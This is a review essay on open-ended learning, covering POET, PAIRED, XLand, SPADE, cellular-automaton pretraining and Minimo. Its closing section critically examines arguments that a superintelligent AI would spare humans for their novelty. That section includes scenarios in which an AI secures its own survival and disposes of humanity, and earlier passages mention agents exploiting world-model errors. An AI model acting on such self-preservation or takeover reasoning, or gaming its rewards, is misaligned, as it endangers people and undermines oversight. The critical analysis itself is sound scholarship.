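Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, added a second model, Gemma-3, which generates the next description based on what the simulation produces. They used Lenia, a version of the Game of Life with continuous space and time, and started from nine descriptions that people had chosen. Each run went through eight descriptions.

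When the simulation had to match only the newest description, the novelty score rose by an average of 0.009 (± 0.004) between the first and last simulation, about a sixth of the average score of 0.052. When it had to match the whole list of descriptions in order, the stages followed one another more coherently, but the score rose by only 0.002, which is no clear change. Repetition appeared within eight steps. In the run that began with a flower, Gemma-3 repeated the word "fragment" in the last four descriptions. Some patterns also faded out and never came back. Eight steps are too few to conclude much about endless novelty.

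Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, object that when a model trained on human text judges what is interesting, nobody can inspect the criteria it uses. They instead use a formula that measures how much the parts of a simulated world differ in their behaviour, and how this difference changes depending on whether it is measured over short or long periods. The formula can work without such a model, but it depends on its designers' idea of complexity instead.

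### The human inputs that remain

People supply the descriptors in an ordinary MAP-Elites search. Kumar and colleagues chose memory use and parallel processes for Core War, and Röpke and colleagues derived their list of settings by reading human-written problem templates. Foundation-Model Self-Play and QD-Rec need no such list, but they rely on models that learned from human writing what counts as different. Using a different model to compare texts in QD-Rec raised the diversity scores for every version of the search but did not change the ranking by quality.

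People also decide what the search should reward. AlphaEvolve needs a scoring program, and Core War has rules that determine which warriors survive. Where no such test exists, the score comes from a person or from a model that stands in for one. When QD-Rec recommended children's books, its fitness score was a real reader's rating of each book. In the other three applications, a language model judged quality using written instructions and a description of the person or company it was advising.

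The language model's standard for what is interesting is the hardest input to remove, because it affects both which variations are generated and which are kept. In most of these systems the model stays fixed, so the archive can supply it with earlier discoveries but cannot change that standard. Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments needed no such standard, because distance was enough to distinguish the robots' finishing places. In richer domains, researchers are replacing people with models that imitate human preferences. Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked, depended on thousands of human choices. Ishida and colleagues mention a 2026 replication in which vision-language models choose the pictures.

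## Environments generated for the learner

Most of these searches changed only the solutions and tested them in a fixed environment. Other researchers let a program change the environment as well.

A fixed environment is useful only for a while. An agent learns little from a maze that it always or never escapes, just as a game player learns little from opponents it always or never beats. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for language models, whose training can become unstable when the material is too advanced and stops bringing gains when it is too simple. The useful range of difficulty shifts as the agent improves, so the environments have to change too.

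### POET, step by step

The POET algorithm builds obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, started each run with flat ground and an untrained walker. POET then repeats four steps:

1. Mutate: it picks courses whose walkers score at least 200 and changes them at random, for example by widening the gaps, until it has 512 candidates.
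2. Filter: it keeps candidates on which a current walker scores between 50 and 300, so that they are neither too hard nor too easy, and gives priority to those least like earlier courses.
3. Train: each walker practises on its own course. The program tries 512 random variations of the walker's neural network and shifts the network towards the better ones.
4. Transfer: it tests walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

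POET keeps 20 courses active and retires the oldest when it adds more. A walker gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when its walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

One example shows why the transfers matter. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on its knees. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET then copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where further training brought its score to 349. When the researchers gave the kneeling walker the same amount of extra training without a transfer, it reached only 309 and never stood up.

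In each of three full runs, POET tested visiting walkers about 19,000 times, and the visitor replaced the course's resident walker in about half of these tests. With transfers between courses turned off, POET solved no courses in the hardest category, which combined tall stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

Training a new walker directly on POET's courses also failed. On three courses with a single type of obstacle, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. Leading a walker towards each target course through gradually harder ones, with as much computation as POET had used, often worked for the easiest of three difficulty categories, but not for the other two.

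The comparison favours POET because the targets were courses it had already solved. POET might never solve a hard course that people picked in advance, and Wang and colleagues offer no guarantee that it would. The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that POET, by way of other courses, reached some skills that neither direct route could reach.

### Counting environments that are new and solved

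The original POET described each course with a few settings for stumps, gaps and roughness. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add parts to this network, so the terrain can become more intricate without a preset limit.

They also needed a new measure of novelty, since they could no longer compare stump heights. Enhanced POET ranks all its walkers, past and present, by how well they do on each course. Suppose walkers A, B and C finish in that order on two courses, but in the order C, A, B on a third. The third course counts as more novel because it rewards different skills. With this measure, nobody has to decide which features of the ground are interesting. On the original type of course, Enhanced POET needed 82% more computation with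 this measure than with the hand-designed one to produce the same variety.

To track progress, the researchers counted the novel environments that a run had created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every walker the run has produced so far, and if a walker later solves it.

By this count, the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET was still finding and solving new courses when its runs ended at 60,000 iterations, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Growth slowed somewhat after 30,000 iterations, which Wang and colleagues attribute to harder courses needing more training. They expect the count to flatten eventually because the walker can physically cross only a limited range of terrain.

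The experiments tested the walkers only on obstacle courses, and the walkers tended to specialise in particular ones. People supplied the walker's body, the physics, the scoring and the thresholds for "too easy" and "too hard".

### Rewarding a designer for regret

POET makes random changes and discards most of the results. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, instead trained a neural network to design environments. It builds a maze by placing the agent, the exit and then the blocks. Its reward is the learner's regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's own:

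regret = U(π*) − U(π)

Here U is the score in that maze, π is the learner and π* is the best possible agent. Nobody knows the best possible agent in advance, so their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent on the same mazes and uses

regret ≈ (second agent's best score) − (learner's average score)

The designer and the second agent try to raise this number, and the learner tries to lower it. Suppose a quick escape earns nearly 1, a slow one earns less and a failure earns 0:

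| Maze | Second agent's best score | Learner's average score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls block off the exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The exit lies beyond a detour the learner usually misses | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| The learner has mastered the maze | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The designer receives a reward of 0.7 for the maze just out of the learner's reach and nothing for the impossible one. A designer rewarded only when the learner fails would choose the impossible maze. Rewarding regret also favors small increases in difficulty. If the learner fails two mazes equally often, the designer receives more for the shorter one because the second agent solves it faster. However, the estimate misses solvable mazes that neither agent solves, giving them a regret of zero.

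PAIRED's mazes required longer and longer routes as training went on. Dennis and colleagues then tested the learner on human-designed mazes it had never seen. It solved two of the hardest in 40% and 18% of attempts. A learner trained against a purely hostile designer solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and one trained on random mazes never solved either. The skill therefore transferred to new layouts, but every layout used the same grid, blocks and goal. They did not test how long the mazes would keep getting harder.

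Several later methods don't use a trained designer. Prioritised Level Replay generates random levels and returns to those with high estimated regret. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) adds mutation, because random generation becomes less likely to produce a suitable level as the agent improves. These methods have no second agent, so they need another way to estimate regret, such as the learner's best score so far on a level minus the score it predicts for itself.

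Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that such estimates of regret can fail badly. In a simulator of robot navigation, the estimates correlated with the agent's success rate and not with its regret, so the agent spent much of its time on levels it had already mastered. They instead scored each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on it. A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, and one it solves 99% of the time scores about 0.01. DÉJÀQ uses the same score for word problems. Their method samples thousands of random levels and trains the agent partly on the highest-scoring ones. It beat the regret-based methods in four sets of environments.

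True regret worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it, so the estimates were at fault, not the principle. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also selects levels by p(1 − p). In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found that existing regret estimates miss challenging levels and that the problem is worse in larger environments. They kept regret and developed a better estimate.

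### XLand and AdA

All these methods search among settings that people have defined, so one response is to define far more of them. XLand, a DeepMind project, generates three-dimensional worlds of platforms and ramps, with games for one to three players. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built the games from about 200 simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. Hide-and-seek needs only two conditions, since one player tries to see the other, who tries to stay unseen. Longer combinations of conditions give more than 10³⁷ two-player games. A world of nine by nine tiles can have more than 10¹⁶ layouts.

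DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes a system that generated tasks neither too hard nor too easy for the agents it was training. There were five generations of agents, each building on the one before. Each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds.

After training, the agents earned some reward in every generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for people. This was a low bar, because satisfying the goal for a single moment was enough. As better evidence of transfer, the trained agents adapted with 30 minutes of further practice to complex new tasks that agents could not learn from scratch, though these tasks still took place in the same simulator. The agents' scores were still improving in the last generation.

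The successor, AdA, did reach one, after about a month of training. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added rules that make objects vanish or turn into others under certain conditions, such as being near each other. The agent often could not see these rules and had to experiment. The new version of XLand had more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. AdA trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games.

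The team then compared AdA with people on 30 new hand-written tasks. Both got better over repeated attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as people did. But people could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using an object as a tool to move another, a situation that almost never arises in XLand.

AdA's pool contained only about one in 4 × 10²⁹ of the possible tasks, so running out of tasks can't have been why it stopped producing novelty. The generator's vocabulary limited variety much sooner. The original XLand's movable objects came in three colours and four shapes, and its goals used a few relations such as near, on, seeing and holding. These combine into an enormous number of tasks, but most exercise the same skills, and none involves money, cooking or language. The team also compared two pools of equal size and found that making the network larger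 helped less when the tasks were simple.

No agent in either project learned from records of human play. People supplied the simulator, the vocabulary of objects and goals, and the rules for filtering tasks.

### Environments written as code

A programming language has a much larger vocabulary, because it can describe any environment a computer can run. OMNI-EPIC (2024) uses language models to write environments as programs. Liu, Yu and colleagues explain in *SPADE* (2026) that a separate language model judges whether each proposed task is interesting enough to accept. This judge is frozen (it does not learn during the run), so it applies the same fixed, largely human standard as the models that judge novelty in evolutionary searches.

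SPADE, released in August 2026, drops the frozen judge and trains the designer. A single language model serves as both designer and agent. It writes a complete environment in Python, including the rules, the effects of each action and the scoring, then acts in that environment over one or many turns. The agent can try something, see what happens and try again, whereas systems that set text problems usually check one final answer.

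The designer also writes a hint for each environment, which may suggest a strategy but must not give the answer. The agent plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and

regret ≈ (average score with the hint) − (average score without it)

The agent with the hint replaces PAIRED's second agent. In one environment about audio, the average score was 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, so the estimated regret was 0.35. If an environment is impossible, the hint makes no difference and the regret is zero.

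The designer's reward gives regret a weight of 0.4 and difficulty a weight of 0.6. The difficulty score is highest when the agent wins between 40% and 60% of the time. With the two smaller models, the estimated regret was below zero for long stretches because the hints misled the agent, yet both models improved. The difficulty score may therefore explain much of the improvement.

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models for 400 steps on games the models had designed themselves. They then tested them on eight sets of unfamiliar problems in mathematics, science, programming and reasoning. For comparison, they trained the same models on RLVE, a set of 400 environments that people had built with adjustable difficulty:

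| Model size (parameters) | Before training | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

The skills transferred beyond the generated games, but unevenly. The largest model's score rose from 70.4 to 75.8 in science and from 43.2 to 47.3 in programming, but it gained only about 1 point on two mathematics competitions. In separate runs, the designer wrote simulated software tools for the agent to use, and the same model's score on one test of multi-step tool use rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

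The supply of useful environments did not appear to plateau during the main run, although the run was short, at 400 steps. The share of environments that the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time rose to about a third by the end. The environments also revealed less of the solution. The share of physics environments that printed the formula the agent needed fell from 25% early on to 5%.

Much of the variety in the environments came from documents written by people. Before writing an environment, the designer reads a passage from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents. When the researchers removed the documents, a measure of diversity fell from 0.68 to 0.04, and at one point the designer produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. When they kept the documents but stopped training the designer and removed its memory of earlier environments, diversity was 0.70, as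 high as in the full system. Training and memory instead kept the difficulty suitable.

Suitable difficulty mattered a great deal. With an untrained designer and no memory, the 30-billion-parameter model's average fell to 40.5, far below its starting score. A fixed set of environments written in advance by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, raised the average to 53.0. The researchers reported each version's best checkpoint, chosen by its average on the same tests, so all the scores are probably slightly inflated.

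People also chose the six skills that the games were meant to exercise. The average was 53.7 with only two of the skills and 58.3 with all six. People wrote the designer's instructions and the training algorithm too, and the model had already learned from human text.

The model now also writes the scoring code, which is a possible source of error. For games, the system checks that the code is valid and runs, but not that the scoring is right. Regret protects against only some scoring errors. If a bug makes winning impossible, the designer earns no regret, but if the designer gets some physics wrong, it may put the same mistake into both the scoring and the hint. The hint would then raise the score, and the designer would be rewarded for teaching the mistake. The improvement on outside tests suggests that such errors did not dominate.

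### Learned world models

Some environments, such as a crowded kitchen where a robot reaches for a cup, are hard to write as code. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what an agent will observe after each action, so it can serve as an environment without anyone writing the rules. Li and colleagues sort these models by whether they predict images, words or a compressed internal description of the situation.

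Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, produces a world from a text description and redraws it in real time as a user moves around. SIMA 2, an agent from the same company, has practised in these worlds. SIMA 2 first learned from recordings of people playing video games, then from its own attempts, with a Gemini model proposing tasks and estimating how well it did. This practice can continue without new human demonstrations, but it is limited to short tasks because Genie 3's worlds stay consistent for only a few minutes. It also does not establish whether new skills would keep appearing over a long run.

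World models can also be combined with the methods for choosing levels. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Güzel and colleagues that applies Prioritised Level Replay to experience generated by a world model, so the agent practises on predicted events of suitable difficulty.

The range of such a generator depends on the recordings that its network learned from, and it is hard to state because no list of colours and shapes limits it. The first Genie, from 2024, learned from internet videos of people playing platform games. People chose what to record and what to do in the recordings, so common actions appear many times and unusual ones rarely or never.

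A simulator written as code applies its rules to any action. A world model's predictions are unreliable for actions unlike any in its recordings, and an agent that earns rewards inside it may learn to exploit the errors. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between the reliability of coded environments and the unlimited variety of learned ones. They add that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct, but have done much less work on measuring its diversity or how closely it matches the real world.

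## Learning that starts without human text

Most zero-data systems, like SPADE's designer, begin as language models trained on human text, so they can't show whether general ability could develop without any human examples. To study this question, some researchers train a language model on artificial data before training it on text. Others start from random parameters and supply only rules and a way to check the results.

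### Sequences from random rules

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, added a stage before ordinary pretraining in which the model reads no language at all. A neural cellular automaton works like the Game of Life, except that a small neural network replaces the fixed rule. To generate a sequence, a program does the following:

1. It fills a 12 × 12 grid at random, with each cell in one of ten states, and gives the small network random parameters that never change.
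2. At each step, the network looks at every cell and its eight neighbours and chooses the cell's next state.
3. The program cuts each grid into 36 blocks of 2 × 2 cells. There are 10⁴, or 10,000, possible blocks, and each counts as one token, the unit that a language model reads.
4. It writes out the grids in order, up to 2,048 tokens, which is enough for about 53 grids.

The program then compresses each sequence with gzip, a common file-compression tool, and discards those that shrink to half their size or less, because they are too regular.

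Every sequence follows a different rule, so memorising rules is of little use. To predict the next grid, the model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids and apply it. Reading a computer program takes a similar skill, since a function defined at the top determines what happens further down. In ordinary text, a model can often guess the next word from familiar phrases, but it can't predict the automaton's next grid that way.

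Some evidence suggests that the models learned this skill. After the automaton stage, they had 22 times as many components that search for earlier occurrences of the current pattern as models with random parameters had. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones.

The first stage used 164 million automaton tokens. After ordinary pretraining on web text, mathematics or code, models that had gone through this stage typically had 4% to 6% lower perplexity than models that had not, and they reached a given perplexity up to 1.6 times faster. The automaton data also outperformed a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of web text by 5%. The gains on reasoning tests were mostly smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

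The supply of random rules is practically endless, but more automaton data did not always bring more benefit. With ten or fifteen states per cell, the benefit peaked at a moderate amount of data, while with two states it was still growing when the experiment ended.

Even simpler programs can produce useful data. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks such as balancing brackets, sorting lists and removing duplicates. Practice on brackets raised a tiny model's accuracy from 10% to 98% when recalling one item from a list of 30 pairs. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled each practice sequence, so it came from the order of the symbols.

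Adding 0.1% to 0.3% of such data helped models of up to 1.3 billion parameters predict text, code and mathematics better. With it, they needed only 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the usual code and 86% of the usual mathematics to predict each equally well.

### Whether the early benefit lasts

In October, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, 2026) repeated one of the automaton experiments and at first got a similar result, a 5.4% improvement. They then changed only the random starting values for the model's token representations, drawing them from a narrower range. This improved the model that had no automaton stage by 9.0%, and the two models became indistinguishable. In this experiment, the automaton data had mostly made up for poor starting values.

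They also asked whether artificial data is worth the computation it uses. With only 100 million tokens of text available, a model trained repeatedly on the same text predicted new text better than one that used part of its computation on artificial data. With plentiful text, artificial data never significantly improved prediction. Automata and brackets did not improve a model with 881 million parameters when it trained on 50 billion tokens in total.

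Artificial data helped when it was added to the text budget and text was very scarce. The benefit was clear with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, roughly the amount of language a person may learn from, but disappeared by 1 billion. As soon as training switched to text, the models began to lose their ability to predict the artificial sequences. Mixing these sequences in throughout training prevented this loss but did not significantly improve the prediction of text.

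Similar evidence comes from *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, September 2026), which compared first stages of training on artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music and protein sequences. The best of these reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a given level of prediction to about 60% of the original number. But a first stage of English Wikipedia did far better, and only it reliably improved scores on language tests. Proteins, a product of biological evolution, gave only a modest benefit, as did random numbers.

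These results make it doubtful that artificial data is a good substitute for text, but they don't rule out a benefit at larger scales. Stern and colleagues' models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues' gains on one dataset grew when they increased model size from 1.6 billion to 3 billion parameters.

In all four studies, the models train on human text after the artificial data. Lee and colleagues' largest model trained on 164 million automaton tokens and then 98 billion tokens of web text, so the automaton supplied less than 0.2% of the total. They hope eventually to do all of pretraining on artificial data and then teach meaning with a small, carefully chosen collection of text. That plan still needs some text, because a model can't learn from an automaton that "chien" is French for "dog".

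### Mathematics from axioms alone

Mathematics is a more promising place to do without human examples, because its results follow from axioms and a program can check them. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, built a system called Minimo that starts with a randomly initialised network and the axioms of one field. They tried it on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, which studies operations that can be undone, such as rotations. Each round has four steps:

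1. The network writes 200 conjectures. A program allows only symbols that could legally come next, so even an untrained network writes well-formed statements.
2. The same network guides a tree search for a proof of each conjecture, much as AlphaZero's network guides its search for moves.
3. The system rates each proved statement by how improbable its proof seemed to the network. It labels the hardest 10% "hard".
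4. The network trains on the proofs and on the labelled statements, so that it can aim for hard but provable conjectures in the next round.

At first Minimo could prove only 10% to 20% of its conjectures, which left little to learn from. It therefore also trains on results from failed proof searches. For example, the network might falsely conjecture that 2 + 1 = 0, and the search might prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. Minimo then stores that proof as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. Without this step, the conjectures became easy and did not get harder again.

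Over five rounds, the proofs of the network's own conjectures became longer:

| Field | Average steps, first round | Average steps, last round | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

Minimo also got better at proving theorems chosen by people that it had never practised, 35 from a logic textbook and ten from a teaching game about arithmetic. It started without human examples and did learn, but its mathematics remained very elementary. Only the final network could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1.

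The conjectures became longer but not deeper. In group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof stated that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Multiplying by e changes nothing, so both sides are obviously e. The proposer in Bailey and colleagues' work on Lean produced similarly cluttered theorems, even though it had learned from human mathematics.

One cause is that Minimo never reuses its theorems. Every proof starts from the axioms, and proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer. Another is that the system looks for difficult theorems but doesn't measure whether they are useful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) similarly argues that rewarding an agent for reaching anything new works in a maze, but that in mathematics only certain new results are interesting.

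Minimo attempted only 1,000 conjectures in each field, so its results are weak evidence of what a much larger run could achieve. People also chose the fields, wrote the axioms and built the proof checker.

### The era of experience

David Silver, a leading researcher on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think learning from experience will overtake learning from human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that the most useful human data is running out and can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. Human judges also limit a system trained on their ratings, because they mark down good ideas whose value they don't see.

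They therefore want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions. For example, someone would eat a cake and report how it tastes, rather than an expert judging whether the recipe looks good. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. Agents would also learn continuously over months or years so they could pursue long-term goals.

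Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago to show why agents need contact with the world. Such an agent might explain physical events by spirits. People had to make and test hypotheses to reach Newton's physics and then quantum mechanics, and an agent would have to do the same.

The proposal still leaves a role for people. A lower resting heart rate is only a partial measure of health, so an agent rewarded for that alone could give bad advice. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users set the goal and report how satisfied they are, while a second network adjusts which measurements the agent is rewarded for. Their main example of the new era, DeepMind's AlphaProof, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and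 Sutton make a good case for learning from experience after training on human data, but a weaker one for leaving human data out.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to leave out human text. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin summarise the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." They describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, from basic movement to new science, and could reinvent language.

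The London company Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). It has since chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). It appears to have published no results, so its plan can't yet be judged. Kahn describes the hiring of six senior researchers and executives, three of whom worked on AlphaStar, which did very badly in tests without human games.

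### A world larger than any simulator

Sutton has also founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that the agent has to keep updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake".

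*The World Is Bigger!* develops this "big world hypothesis" mathematically by treating the agent as part of its environment, so enlarging the agent doesn't remove the limit.

If the hypothesis is right, an agent in the real world will never run out of things to learn. The hide-and-seek agents and AdA, by contrast, eventually stopped producing new behaviour in their simulators. But a simulator simpler than the world can still be useful, as long as it contains something the agent hasn't mastered. Go, for example, has given programs something to learn for years.

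Gathering real experience is also slow. At one step per second, a robot would need about 3,200 years to match AdA's 100 billion training steps, and a thousand robots sharing their experience would need more than three years. Continuous learning is also difficult because neural networks tend to forget old skills as they learn new ones. Sutton considers this "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop.

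Silver's and Sutton's companies may disagree on this point. Huang and Lin write that Ineffable's agent will learn in "a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulator, Sutton's objection applies.

### Text as a record of past search

Human text gives a learner the results of a very long search with little effort. Someone can read in a second that a mushroom is poisonous, but the first people to find out may have died. Text also records which questions people found worth asking, and Minimo had no such record. In Silver and Sutton's example, people took thousands of years of observation and experiment to go from explaining the physical world with spirits to explaining it with quantum mechanics. A learner without text would have to repeat much of that work. It might think faster than people, but many of its experiments would take just as long.

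Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered closed problems with exact rewards but did not extend to the open-ended problems of the real world. Language models gained their breadth by training on human text.

The argument that text saves learners time and effort doesn't show that they can't learn without it. Humans evolved without any text to learn from. Text can also pass on mistakes, and in Go the self-taught program overtook the one that imitated experts because it could play millions of games quickly and learn the exact result of each. A medical researcher can't run millions of trials on patients, so what earlier doctors wrote down is much harder to replace.

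### How far a human-free start has gone

Without human examples, programs have become superhuman at board games, and agents have learned to handle new tasks in simulated worlds. In formal mathematics, Minimo got only as far as elementary exercises. Each system's skills were limited to the game, simulator or proof checker that people supplied.

None of these systems learned a human language, broad knowledge of the world or the ability to do scientific research. The models that settled famous mathematical conjectures in 2026 had all started from human text. A much larger version of Minimo that could store and reuse its lemmas would be a fairer test of how far a system can get in mathematics without human text.

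## The argument that AI would preserve humans for their novelty

Some writers argue that a powerful AI would keep people alive, even if it did not care about them, because it would still need them as a source of new things to learn. This need would be instrumental, meaning that the AI would need people as a means to its goals.

### Versions of the argument

Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. In newer versions of the idea, people supply novelty instead of labour.

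*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, an online essay, gives the most detailed version of the argument. It treats learning as compression, in which a learner finds the patterns in data and stores those instead of the data. Better compression means more accurate beliefs, which help with any goal, so almost any superintelligence would have reason to keep improving its compression. To do so, it needs complexity it did not generate itself. The essay calls self-play "sterile" because it only works out the implications of what the system already knows. It argues that stars and gas planets offer little to learn, while human civilisation and the rest of life on Earth are the largest known source of complexity, so an AI that destroyed them would destroy its own training data.

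The essay's example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Somewhere in space it may meet a rival that turns everything into screwdrivers, and some obscure pattern in human civilisation might help the paperclip AI win. It therefore preserves the civilisation and avoids interfering with people, which would contaminate the data. It secures its own survival, quietly leaves the planet and continues to observe.

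*AI Needs Us?* argues that no model of humanity can replace the original, because a model always leaves something out, as a map leaves out part of a city. Some systems may also be computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run. If human society is like this, an AI that destroyed it could never work out what people would have done next.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has based an AI safety plan on a version of this argument. Fortune (2023) reported his view that a maximally curious AI would be safe, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI that eliminated people would gain only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots, and would lose the information associated with humanity.

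*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023) is a letter to a future AI, written in the hope that it would appear in the AI's training data. It argues from option value that an AI that expects to learn much more should keep people in case it later finds a use for them, since bringing them back might take more resources than keeping them. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) updates the letter and adds that, among billions of people, a few may produce insights far outside anything seen before. *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* (2026) suggests that people could help an AI find the limits of its own knowledge.

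These texts mostly predict that AI will preserve humans or plead with it to do so. *Mitigating Solipsistic Model Collapse via Substrate-Dependent Epistemic Foraging* instead proposes building a need for people into the AI by giving it the goal of making possible futures as varied as possible. The AI would then protect people as "External Entropy Generators". LessWrong, the forum where the proposal appeared, automatically rejected it as text that relied on a language model. The design also has an obvious fault, because random noise is more varied than anything people do, and the AI could therefore meet its goal with a large supply of noise generators.

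### Five premises

The best parts of these versions combine into one argument:

1. A powerful AI needs a continuing supply of learnable novelty to pursue almost any long-term goal well.
2. It cannot produce enough of this novelty by itself.
3. Human society is the best source, considering what it costs to keep.
4. The AI will recognise this and act on it.
5. Acting on it means that people live freely and well.

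The argument depends on all five premises, so it is more fragile than it seems. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

People could also survive for other reasons, including trade with AIs. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, the economist James Miller, who co-wrote the letter to a future AI, puts humanity's chances of survival at 10% to 40%. He thinks the best hope is that even an AI with the wrong goals would see a practical benefit in preserving people.

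### Whether an AI would keep needing novelty

*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists gathering information about the world among the incentives an AI would have whatever its goal. This is plausible, but the incentive may not stay strong. In one variant of Zhu and Van Roy's insatiable bandit, an agent can keep learning forever for almost no extra reward. Similarly, an AI that makes paperclips in nearly perfect factories could always have more to learn, but almost none of it would help it make more paperclips.

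Defenders use the rival in space to answer this, because a small advantage could decide a contest between two superintelligences. But the rival is another AI, and the paperclip maker could presumably learn more about it by building and studying other AIs than by studying humans. The defenders' best reply is that living things may have built the rival. Chakrabarti points out that humans are a real example of an advanced species produced by evolution, and an AI that expects to meet others might want to study the one example it has.

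The novelty must also be something an AI can learn from. *AI Needs Us?* measures people's value by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can reproduce something. By that measure, random noise scores higher than people, as the blogger Scott Alexander warns in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* objected that an AI trying to learn as much as possible would also have to compute the digits of pi forever, and could use people's atoms to build the computers. The author replied that a superintelligence would prefer complex subjects to simple ones.

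Epiplexity, which counts only learnable structure, would make that reply more precise. Noise and the digits of pi both score low. The digits score low because a learner can either compute them with a short program or can't distinguish them from random ones. Human society would probably score much higher, although no one seems to have estimated how much.

### Whether an AI could supply its own novelty

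AlphaZero became superhuman at chess through self-play, by working out the implications of the rules, so the claim that self-play produces nothing new is too broad. The claim does hold for facts that nobody can derive, which a system has to get from outside.

Closed loops also stall often enough to give the argument some support. Outside checks and material have prevented or delayed such stalls. People built or wrote nearly all of these, but none of them is a living person, and a proof checker, for example, would keep working if its makers disappeared.

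The best evidence for the preservation argument comes from SPADE, whose environment designer lost almost all its variety without human-written passages to read. This shows that current systems depend on human material for variety. But those passages already existed, so the result supports preserving human writing rather than humans themselves. To support the preservation argument, an experiment would have to show that new human material still helps after existing records and non-human sources have stopped helping. None of the closed-loop studies tested this.

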